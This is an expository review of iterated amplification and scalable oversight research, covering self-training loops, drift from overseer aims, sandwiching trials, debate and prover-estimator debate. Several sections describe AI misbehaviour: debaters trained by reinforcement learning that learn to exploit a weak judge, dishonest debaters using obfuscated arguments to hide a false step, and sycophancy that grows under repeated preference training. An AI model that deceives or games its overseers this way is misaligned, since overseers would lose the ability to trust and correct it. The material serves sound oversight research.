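A composite uses many calls, and the same number of calls could instead be used for repeated attempts at the whole question. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts achieve. Their main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must repair real programs and hidden tests check whether the repair works.

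GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0 per cent of the problems in one attempt. With eight attempts per problem, at least one repair was correct for 79.0 per cent. The system then chose a repair without seeing the hidden tests, using model calls to reject repairs that looked faulty and to compare the rest in pairs. The chosen repairs solved 76.4 per cent of the problems, achieving 78 per cent of the possible gain from 67.0 to 79.0.

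So accuracy can rise by more than nine points without any decomposition. This casts some doubt on the results for recursive language models, because their main comparison didn't include choosing among several GPT-5 attempts. The doubt hardly applies to OOLONG-Pairs, because a model that scores 0.1 would gain little from a few more attempts.

Repeated attempts also have a limit. If q is the model's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − q)ᵏ. Averaged over all problems, this falls as k increases, but never below the share of problems with q = 0, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call blind spots. Going from eight attempts to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct repair from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent, a single extra problem.

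The system failed on 118 problems, and for 105 of them none of the eight repairs was correct. Some of these 105 may have faulty tests, and others might be solved with many more attempts. The study didn't try splitting them into parts, but problems like these are where to look for any advantage that splitting has over repetition, since helpers might each solve part of a problem that no single attempt gets right.

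Choosing among attempts was sometimes the weaker part. With the same repairs, written by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the system achieved 24 per cent of the possible gain when the judge saw limited information and 40 per cent when it could also look at the program's other files. In other tests, a poor judge did worse than a simple rule, or even worse than a single attempt. An overseer who combines answers from several copies faces the same difficulty, because a correct answer helps only if the overseer can recognise it.

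### Tasks without a known answer

All of these studies measured success against a known answer, whether the value of an expression, the correct option in a multiple-choice test, a legal move, or a set of hidden tests. Even in Ought's study of medical papers, where people supplied the answers, they mostly agreed about what each paper contained. This is a reasonable way to score an experiment, but none of the studies therefore tested the fifth claim, that the model keeps the overseer's aims.

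Some of the techniques also depend on answers being simple. Meyerson and colleagues counted two votes as equal only if they matched exactly, which works for a move in a puzzle. If 20 copies wrote a paragraph about which of two transit designs is better for a city, no two paragraphs would match. Another model could group them by meaning, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but then the result would depend on how it does so, such as whether it counts "Design A, if fares stay low" as a vote for Design A.

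Comparing answers in pairs avoids the matching problem, but the judge then needs a standard for what makes one answer better. Hidden tests eventually show whether that standard was good for software, but only the overseer's judgement can show this for the transit designs. If every copy of the model gives outlying districts too little weight, their answers will agree, and a large majority will look like strong evidence for the wrong design.

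## Training language models on their own amplified answers

A language model that answers better with helpers, extra attempts or written reasoning can train on those better answers, so that it later gives them without these aids. Several groups have done this since 2021, adding the distillation step that most studies of question-splitting leave out. But hardly any of these training loops include a human overseer, so something else has to determine which answers count as better.

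### Expert iteration

The pattern for such loops comes from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber named it expert iteration in 2017, in work on the game Hex. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, from the same year, which started from random play and learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a number v between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore hundreds of continuations. The search spends more effort on moves that keep leading to good positions, so the share of effort that a move receives, π(a), is a better guide than p(a). Once the game is over, the network trains to make this quantity small (apart from a technical term that limits the size of its parameters):

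(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The sum is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to suggest immediately what the search took hundreds of steps to find. This training corresponds to distillation, and the search to amplification. The next search starts from better suggestions.

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent, but the search spends 40 per cent of its effort there. The network will train towards 40 per cent. If the sacrifice is a mistake, AlphaZero will lose games by playing it. Then z is −1, v falls for the positions that follow, and later searches avoid them. The rules of the game determine z, so training can correct the mistake without a person noticing it.

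Iterated amplification has a counterpart to π but none to z, the outside score. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, argued that this makes AlphaGo a misleading precedent, because the outside score keeps such a system aimed at winning. He imagined a network whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the result for another 200 steps, and repeats the process. If the original network can't get arbitrarily good by running longer, this won't help. The system will converge on some choice of moves, but nothing in the loop tests whether those moves still win games.

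Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person has only a short time. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people's judgments keep improving with more thought and help. If a planner's view of two transit designs would keep improving in this way, the amplification loop has something to converge to.

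Many training loops for language models avoid the problem by using an outside score. In STaR, a 2022 method, for example, a model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. This is expert iteration, and it can make a model much more capable, but the supervision comes from the known answers.

### Early versions without known answers

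In 2021 Han and colleagues at OpenAI described a way of training GPT-3 to translate in terms of "amplification" and "distillation". The model first translated a few sentences without examples. With these translations as examples in the prompt, it translated many more sentences, and did so better than before. The researchers then trained it to produce the new translations without examples in the prompt. A further stage used human-written sentences as a check. The model translated each one and then learned to recover the original from its translation. On a standard English–French test, the system got the best score at the time among systems trained without human translations.

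*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, by Huang and colleagues at Google in 2022, used voting instead. The model, PaLM, wrote many chains of reasoning for each question and was trained on those that ended in the most common answer. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems with a single chain rose from 56.5 to 73.5 per cent, nearly the 74.4 per cent that voting had achieved before training. Voting among copies of the trained model scored 82.1 per cent. This supports the third claim, that distillation keeps most of the gain and a better model makes a better composite, although there was only one round of training.

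In 2024 Yu and colleagues at Meta, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried to distil four methods that make a model spend more computation on an answer, and succeeded with three. One of the three uses a simple decomposition: it compares two answers by judging them on separate criteria and merging the verdicts. The method that failed was step-by-step reasoning on mathematics, where the distilled model did poorly when it had to answer at once. The 2018 puzzle experiment had avoided this risk by using tasks that a network was known to be able to learn to solve in a single pass.

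Voting is a weak substitute for a game result, because it measures agreement and not correctness. A small calculation shows what may happen over several rounds. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a copy of the model gives the right one with probability p. Three copies vote, and the model trains until it is right as often as the vote was. Its new probability is

p′ = 3p² − 2p³

Now take a test on which the model starts at 60 per cent for 70 of the questions and at 40 per cent for the other 30:

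| Rounds of training | Right on the 70 questions | Right on the 30 questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 68.9% |

The average rises every round, but the model also becomes almost certain of the wrong answer to 30 questions. In a game, losing would have exposed such a mistake, but here the model's copies only agree with each other increasingly often.

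In real training, what a model learns on one question affects its answers to others, so some of the 30 might improve along with the 70. An overseer is there largely to catch mistakes, and could also notice this one.

### Deep Cogito

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up founded by former Google employees, has made the most prominent claim to have used iterated amplification on current language models. It released its first open models in April 2025 and said it had trained them by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", another name for iterated amplification.

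Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes a method that repeats two steps. The model first uses extra computation to find a better solution, then trains to produce that solution without it. Each round starts from the improved model. In a footnote, the company compares the first step to techniques such as chain of thought, checking answers, and sampling several responses. It says it used the method in all domains, not only in those, such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result.

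This could describe a larger version of the 2022 self-improvement experiment. It leaves out nearly everything needed to judge the method:

- how many rounds the company ran
- how much the model improved in each round
- what decided which answers to train on, especially outside mathematics and coding
- how the same starting models would have done with one round, or with ordinary training on the same data

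A small team at Deep Cogito built the company's first models in about 75 days, starting from existing Llama and Qwen models. They had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The company reported that they beat other open models of the same size on most standard tests, and that the largest also beat Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the loop, because the rival models had different training data and methods. The results may just show that the company trains models well. Scores for the same model after one, two and three rounds would be much more informative.

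In July 2025 Deep Cogito released four more models and emphasized the comparison with AlphaGo more. According to its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), ordinary reasoning models improve mainly by searching for longer, whereas the company's models develop a better "intuition" for where to search. Deep Cogito trained three of the new models mainly to give better answers without visible reasoning. For the largest, with 671 billion parameters, it also trained the reasoning itself, using a signal that discouraged the model from wandering.

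Its best-known claim is that this model matches DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with reasoning chains that are 60 per cent shorter. The announcement's summary compares the model with R1, but the detailed results compare it with R1 0528, a later version. DeepSeek has said that on one mathematics contest the original used about 12,000 tokens per question and the later version about 23,000. If those figures are typical, chains 60 per cent shorter than the later version's would use about 9,200 tokens, only 23 per cent fewer than the original's.

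Nobody appears to have published an independent check of the 60 per cent figure. The technology news site VentureBeat repeated it and attributed the model's results to internal benchmarks. It also described an example from the company's own testing, in which the Cogito model used fewer than 100 tokens and R1 more than 200 to answer whether a train travelling at 80 miles per hour can cover 240 miles in under two and a half hours. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the measurement because the models are open, but outsiders can't find out why the chains are shorter without the training data and procedure, which aren't open.

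Even if confirmed, the figure would be weak evidence for better intuition, because the company trained the model not to wander, and a model can learn to write less without learning anything about which approach will work. Better scores on answers given without reasoning would be stronger evidence that distillation had transferred a skill. Deep Cogito claims such improvements over the corresponding Llama models, again based on its own tests.

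Neither announcement describes a human overseer or any splitting of questions. Chain of thought does break a problem into steps, but a single copy of the model writes them all and sees the whole problem. The company's total cost of under $3.5 million for eight models includes "human data generation", so people had some part in the work, which could have been anything from writing prompts to judging answers. Deep Cogito's description on the download page for its smallest model repeats the claim about the method but doesn't explain the training.

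Deep Cogito presents the method as a way to train a model beyond the limits of any overseer's intelligence. Christiano also wanted to go beyond those limits, but by giving the overseer helpers, so that the overseer's judgement still decided what a good answer was. If the model's own checks decide this instead, the fifth claim, that the model keeps the overseer's aims, doesn't apply. Deep Cogito's work may support the second and third claims, but the published details aren't enough to tell.

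### The same words for learning from a teacher

Researchers have also used the terms for methods even less related to the proposal. *SAGE-32B* (Jha, Paudel and colleagues, January 2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline for a model that uses software tools, and abbreviates part of the method as IDA. The better answers in this pipeline come from a stronger model.

They collected five million examples of a DeepSeek teacher model working through tasks in many steps, and trained a smaller Qwen model on them. When the smaller model later failed a task, the teacher criticised the attempt and wrote a corrected version, and the smaller model learned from both. In a final stage, they rewarded the smaller model when its calls to other programs ran correctly, so the score came from outside the model.

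This is a sensible way to train a small model, but it can't show that a model improves by learning from copies of itself. It also needs a teacher that already does the task well, and no such teacher exists for the tasks Christiano had in mind. Deep Cogito similarly says that smaller models inherit the limits of the larger models they learn from.

The headline mathematics result comes from voting among 32 answers. With voting, the trained model scored 91.8 per cent on a test where the original Qwen model had scored 82.3 per cent. In its standard mode, the trained model scored only 78.9 per cent, below the original. Jha and colleagues attribute the drop to training that made the model strict about the format of its tool calls. So on this test the improvement appears only with the extra computation, and distillation did not transfer it to the model's standard mode.

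### Whether small departures compound

Without an outside score, repeated copying must preserve the overseer's aims. Yudkowsky's main worry in 2018 was that the copies would be imperfect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his objections with Christiano's replies inserted.

He thought that exact imitation of a good person would be safe, because the copy would have the person's good qualities and no others. But exact imitation is extremely hard. It is easier to build a program that beats a famous Go master than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. A real system would therefore have to use approximate copies, and Yudkowsky wanted to know how quickly safety declines as the copies get less accurate.

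He used the letter D for the degree of imperfection and called an imperfect copy a D-imitation. The amplification step combines many D-imitations into a group. The next round makes an imperfect copy of that group, which he called a DD-imitation. One of his conditions for taking a practical interest in the proposal was that both kinds of copy reliably preserve the goodness of the people they imitate. Each further round adds a layer of copying, and small departures may add up or grow.

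How bad this is depends on how the copy is imperfect. A copy identical to Christiano except slightly less clever would probably be about as trustworthy as he is. A copy that merely seems human to anyone who talks to it is much less reassuring, since it could have any bad property that people can't detect. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's cube as requested but also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A tester could easily confirm that the program solves the cube but would find it hard to rule out such hidden behavior.

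Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He proposed to let the overseer see how the model reasons, as well as its answers. The overseer would be smarter than the model because it would have several copies to help it. He also wanted methods that search for the situations in which a model would behave worst. Copies could then make many ordinary mistakes, as long as none was pursuing a harmful goal. He said that if either part of this plan proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

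Christiano's answer depends on the training not pushing the model towards bad aims. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that such pressure obviously exists, since even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employers'. Christiano replied that removing the pressure was a goal and that he hadn't claimed to have achieved it. He listed several ways it could arise, including ideas that spread among the people in the system because they are catchy.

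A simple formula separates two parts of the disagreement. Let dₙ be the size of the departure from the overseer's aims after n rounds. Each round passes on some multiple a of the old departure and adds a new one of size e:

dₙ₊₁ = a·dₙ + e

If e is 1 and there is no departure at the start, the departure never exceeds 2 when a is 0.5. After 20 rounds, it reaches 20 when a is 1 and about 187 when a is 1.2. So the danger depends on whether each round shrinks or enlarges the departures from earlier rounds, and on how large the new ones are.

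Another commenter thought the argument might depend on whether there is a "broad basin of corrigibility". A corrigible system is roughly one that helps people correct it. If an approximately corrigible model would act to make itself more corrigible, each round would repair some of the damage from earlier ones, and a would be below 1. Otherwise, the commenter thought, the model would probably lose its corrigibility through distillation. Nobody in the exchange had data on either possibility.

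### An experiment on traits over many rounds

The closest thing to a measurement came in May 2026. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models an unusual trait, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, to see whether the trait would grow. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

The University of Chicago team tested seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, contempt for humanity, pessimism about the shares of the chip company Nvidia, and a general tendency to give harmful advice. For each trait, they trained the first model to show it using a small set of examples. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each generation's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as growing if its score was at least 15 points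 above the first trained model's in any round from the fourth onwards.

The study compared imitation with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected answer less likely. The preferred answers came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model.

| Type of training | Where each round starts | What happened to the traits |
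|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers to requests for advice | The original model | Mostly faded or held steady |
| Imitating longer documents | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Preferring the newest model's answers | The previous round's model | Grew under a wide range of settings |
| Preferring the newest model's answers | The original model | Mostly did not grow |

With imitation, traits rarely grew, and small changes to training could stop the growth. The belief in luck grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and later ones on 30 or 40. With 26 examples at the start, it almost disappeared by the sixth round. The team repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, keeping the first model and changing only the random choices in later training. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats, and the belief in luck in none. When they retrained the first model as well,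 no repeat reproduced the growth. With more data, the blissful trait stayed roughly constant for 20 rounds.

When imitation did strengthen a trait, the text usually became incoherent. One model reached almost the maximum score for superstition by answering mostly in lucky emojis. Developers would notice such text long before releasing the model, which gives some protection against strengthened traits reaching users.

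Traits did grow when each round of preference training continued from the last, in some runs to an extreme. GPT-4o-mini still rated the answers as fairly coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. The traits grew because the training repeatedly rewards the model for being more like its latest version and less like the original. Roe and colleagues compare this to a company that keeps updating a model on feedback from users who like flattery.

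Starting each round from the original model almost always removed the effect. In the one exception, which combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, the trait stopped growing after the second round. Imitation training that continued from the previous model did not reproduce the growth seen with preference training.

Christiano and his co-authors expected many important applications of iterated amplification to need distillation by reward. If they were right, the version of the method that practical tasks need is closer to the one setting in which traits grew reliably. Restarting each round from the original model might help, but that round's data would then have to teach the new model everything that earlier rounds had added.

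### Why the experiment does not settle the objection

In terms of the formula, the Chicago experiment started with a large departure and measured how later rounds changed it. For imitation, a was usually 1 or less. This is evidence against the idea that every flaw in a model keeps growing once the model trains on its own output. An earlier study by other researchers, however, had found that a political slant in GPT-2 grew under such training.

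But the experiment didn't measure e, the new departures that each round of iterated amplification would add, because it had no amplification step. Nobody combined answers from several copies or asked a model to do anything the previous one couldn't. Yudkowsky's D-imitations were supposed to work together on problems that none of them understood alone, and he expected trouble from this collaboration as well as from the copying.

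An overseer would also change the result, but the direction is hard to predict. An overseer who dislikes flattery could reject it each round and push *a* below 1, while one who enjoys it or doesn't notice it would apply the same steady pressure as the preference training. Researchers can study users' tastes in advance, but an overseer may miss a subtle change because the model's own copies prepared the information.

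The test is also limited by its choice of traits, because Roe and colleagues could detect only the tendencies they thought to measure, such as superstition. Their traits were also obvious, and foreign to the original model. A fresh copy of that model has its own habits, so a trait may fade because those habits replace it. The paper cites a theoretical result that repeated training strengthens tendencies a model already has. If the original model tends to neglect people who live far from the centre of a city, a return to that habit would count as stability in this kind of test, even though the transit plans would get worse.

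For the same reason, fading can also be harmful, since the model has to learn and keep the overseer's aims too. Suppose a planner teaches a model in the first round to give more weight to outlying districts. If this behaves like the traits that faded, later models will gradually lose it unless the planner keeps teaching it. The blissful models that stayed the same for 20 rounds are more encouraging here, because they show that a learned tendency can survive repeated imitation when there is enough data.

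## Tests of human judges helped by AI: dialogue, critique and debate

Most of the experiments that trained language models had no human overseer. Other experiments do have one, who chats with a model, reads its criticism of an answer, or judges a debate between two copies of it. Few of these experiments require the person to split a question into parts, but they still bear on iterated amplification, which also needs people to judge better with a model's help than without it.

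### Sandwiching

Testing whether people can supervise a model on questions beyond their own knowledge requires someone who knows the answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a test design called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model knows more than the supervisors but less than available experts. The supervisors try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end.

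Cotra's example is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician could read, along with plenty of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training would supervise the model and have to get sound advice from it without asking a clinician or looking anything up. Clinicians would then check how well the supervisors had done.

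Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first trial at Anthropic, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered two kinds of multiple-choice question. MMLU consists of exam questions on specialised subjects, and QuALITY of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. They could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant in any way they liked. These are the percentages of correct answers:

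| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The model alone, one attempt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| The model alone, best of 20 attempts with written reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A person working with the model did far better than either alone, and about ten points better than the best of the model's 20 attempts, as chosen by a second model. Extra computation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the second model may have chosen badly. The result supports the second claim behind iterated amplification, that an overseer (here a person) working with a model does better than one copy of the model alone.

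Some participants also found their own ways of splitting MMLU questions. They asked for particular facts and definitions before asking the whole question. They also asked separately whether each of the four options was true, and reset the chat each time so that the model couldn't see its earlier replies, which is close to consulting several copies of the model. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Bowman and colleagues didn't measure how much these habits helped, so this is only suggestive evidence for the first claim, that people can split real tasks usefully.

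The participants became overconfident on MMLU. With the model's help, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75. On 84 of the 100 questions, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent. At that confidence, about one of the 84 answers should have been wrong, but around 16 were. Participants sometimes accepted a false statement because it sounded plausible and they had no way to check it. A model trained on these answers would also learn the mistakes.

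The trial was also easier than the real problem. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor could not do on a task beyond human judgement, though their accuracy barely improved as they went along. On each task, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants for doing too well unaided. These two scored 84 and 89 per cent alone, more than the average participant scored with the model's help. Nobody trained the model on the results, so the trial provides no evidence about distillation.

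### Critique and debate up to 2024

In a critique experiment, a model points out flaws in an answer and a person decides whether they are real. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries in this way.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that a true answer would be easier to defend than a false one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

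Parrish and colleagues tested short debates in 2022 and found no benefit. Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with human debaters. One of the researchers recalls hiring half of New York University's debate team in a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did the same that year on a wider range of tasks, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

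| Study | Task | Judge | Information gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, 2022 | Finding flaws in summaries | People | None, since the judge could read the text | People found flaws they would have missed |
| Parrish, 2022 | QuALITY questions | People | Partial, since judges had little time with the story | None from short debates |
| Michael, 2023 | QuALITY questions | People | Only the debaters could read the story | Debate beat consultancy |
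| Khan, 2024 | QuALITY questions | People and models | Only the debaters could read the story | Debate beat consultancy |
| Kenton, 2024 | Texts, mathematics, code, logic and images | Models as strong as the debaters or weaker | A hidden text in some tasks, only a difference in ability in others | Smaller than in the earlier work, and little without a hidden text |

Debate helped most where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarises the results the same way, and adds that without such a gap in information, extra turns of debate brought no further improvement. This makes sense because a judge who hasn't seen the text can only guess between two answers, so almost any honest quotation is useful. Iterated amplification is supposed to work both on tasks that are too long for the overseer to read and on tasks that the overseer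 could read but not understand. A hidden text is a fair model of the first kind but a poor model of the second.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant may have to defend an answer it would never have given, which can make consultancy look worse than it is. Beating consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate is better than giving the judge a model's honest answer.

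### Newer results

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that missing comparison. It compares debate with both consultancy and judging an answer without any argument, on tasks with checkable answers, and reaches the conclusion in its title. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) had each participant judge only one debate, and also reached the conclusion in its title. The two conclusions seem to conflict about model judges, though differences between the tasks may explain this. If people and weak models respond differently to debate, experiments with model judges, which are much cheaper, are a doubtful guide to how well people would do.

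The largest comparison of judges of different strength, by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also used models as judges. They paired many models as judges and debaters, and measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. This is encouraging, and one would expect it when both sides have the debater's extra skill.

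Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen in a chain of oversight, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next supervisor. They considered a final model rated 400 points above the first supervisor, a gap at which the weaker player would be expected to win one contest in 11. The estimated chance of success for debate was 51.7 per cent, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. For three other oversight games, in which guessing almost never works, the estimates were between 9 and 14 per cent.

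They name iterated amplification among the methods that rely on this kind of chain. But they ran only single steps and multiplied the probabilities, which assumes the steps are independent. Each supervisor was also a single model, whereas iterated amplification keeps the same human overseer and adds helpers. The percentages are therefore not estimates for iterated amplification, but they do show that a promising result for one step guarantees little about several steps in a row.

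Researchers have also taken debate further than amplification as a training method. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

No published experiment appears to compare amplification with debate directly. The demonstration in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), a natural place for such a comparison, covers only debate, consultancy and a method called propaganda. The paper also argues that the usual measure, how often the judge is right, is the wrong one, because for training it matters more whether a model earns a higher score by telling the truth than by deceiving.

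### Mistakes that nobody can find

In a long debate, the debaters divide the question into smaller claims and pursue only one at each level. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer objects to one function. The first model defends the function by tracing what it does, and the reviewer objects to one step in the trace, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version. The human judge now only has to check which version is installed. If every claim divided into ten and there were six levels, the argument would have a million claims at the lowest level, but the debate would reach only one of them.

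This works only if the honest side knows which branch contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. To qualify, judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The team found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use a vague word and decide later what it meant, so the new rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. (With human debaters, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point played the copy.)

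One tactic survived, in which the dishonest debater makes an argument so long that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and they could construct one for every physics question they studied.

They also show how to construct one in formal logic for any false claim F. The debater picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, each about 50 per cent likely to be true. Reading → as "implies", the argument looks like this:

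- F, because of two claims:
  - A, because of two claims:
    - Step 1: B → A
    - Step 2: (B → A) → A
  - A → F, because of two claims:
    - Step 3: C → (A → F)
    - Step 4: (C → (A → F)) → (A → F)

If all four steps were true, F would follow. Since F is false, one step must be false, but which one depends on facts that nobody in the debate knows:

| The facts | The false step |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | Step 1 |
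| A is false and B is false | Step 2 |
| A is true and C is true | Step 3 |
| A is true and C is false | Step 4 |

Each step is 75 per cent likely to be true. The debater can divide each step in two again, and after ten levels there are 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false. The honest debater can only object that some step must be wrong. A judge who checked ten steps at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

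Judges who refused all such arguments would also refuse many correct ones that are long and fail if any one step is wrong. In one honest physics argument, the team had written out about 30 steps and was less than halfway through. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably asking too much.

They think the problem "might be an important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate". A comment under their post explains that in iterated amplification, the problem occurs when the overseer splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. The resulting tree looks just like a good one unless somebody expands all of it.

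Prime numbers give a simple example. Computers can quickly tell that a very large number isn't prime without finding any of its divisors, and for some numbers no known method could find the divisors in a reasonable time. Suppose that N is such a number, the product of two huge primes, and that the question is whether N is prime. The model X could answer correctly if H, the overseer, asked it directly. But H splits the question instead:

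- Is N prime?
  - Does N have a divisor in range 1? X answers no.
  - Does N have a divisor in range 2? X answers no.
  - H asks the same about each range up to 1,000, and X always answers no.

The smaller prime is in one of the 1,000 ranges. If it is equally likely to be in any of them, "no" is the best guess each time, and 999 of the answers are right. H combines the answers and concludes that N is prime. Distillation then trains X to give this wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly. Voting among copies wouldn't help, because they would all make the same reasonable guess. Anyone who checked a sample of the subanswers would find them 99.9 per cent accurate.

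Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work in a debate, because a search for divisors looks very different from an honest proof. They worried more about the physics arguments, because they saw no reliable way to tell honest ones from dishonest ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way round the problem. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, gaining if it is right and losing if it is wrong. The process repeats with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

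Suppose the prover claims that N is prime and divides the search for a divisor into ten ranges. The estimator knows that N isn't prime, so it replies that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is 90 per cent likely to be true. The prover doesn't know where the divisor is either. If it picks a range and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.1 when the range has no divisor and loses 0.9 when it has one. Its average gain is

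0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Calling the estimate too high also scores zero on average. The dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the mistake, because the estimator can win without finding it.

Honest provers face a stricter requirement. An estimator could reject a sound argument by doubting every subclaim slightly, so the argument has to withstand small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it ρ-stable if the following holds whenever each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

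P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

An argument that needs all of its ten subclaims has ρ = 10. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence does better, with a lower ρ. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. The majority would disappear only if about 100 of the 400 were wrong. If each has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance of that many errors is at most 4ε, so ρ = 4.

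With these definitions, the paper proves that an honest prover wins on average if it has a stable argument and can answer every subquestion in it. It also proves that a dishonest prover gains almost nothing from a wrong answer, even with an unstable argument, against an estimator that uses only moderately more computation. The original version had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects this.

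"Moderately" is accurate only when the numbers are small. The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels, which is 1/4,096 when ρ = 4 and there are five levels. These are worst-case bounds, but they suggest that the training signal might be very weak.

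Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought that a judge could stay safe by rejecting every suspicious argument. The difficulty, in her view, was accepting honest arguments that look the same. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a simpler account, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) agree that it remains open whether most questions have stable arguments. They can show that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but someone then has to judge whether the evidence is independent. In the comments on their post, Irving added that the two debaters must have similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could hide a mistake that the estimator would misjudge.

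The protocol has had one small trial. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both prover and estimator on QuALITY questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. Neither role learned much. The smallest estimator was right about 60 per cent of the time throughout training, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a published example, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support.

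Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the theory. Their debates were short and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the trial couldn't test the protocol's main purpose. It mostly shows that small models are bad at splitting claims and estimating probabilities. Irving complained more broadly in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too small in various ways to detect obfuscation.

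### What carries over to iterated amplification

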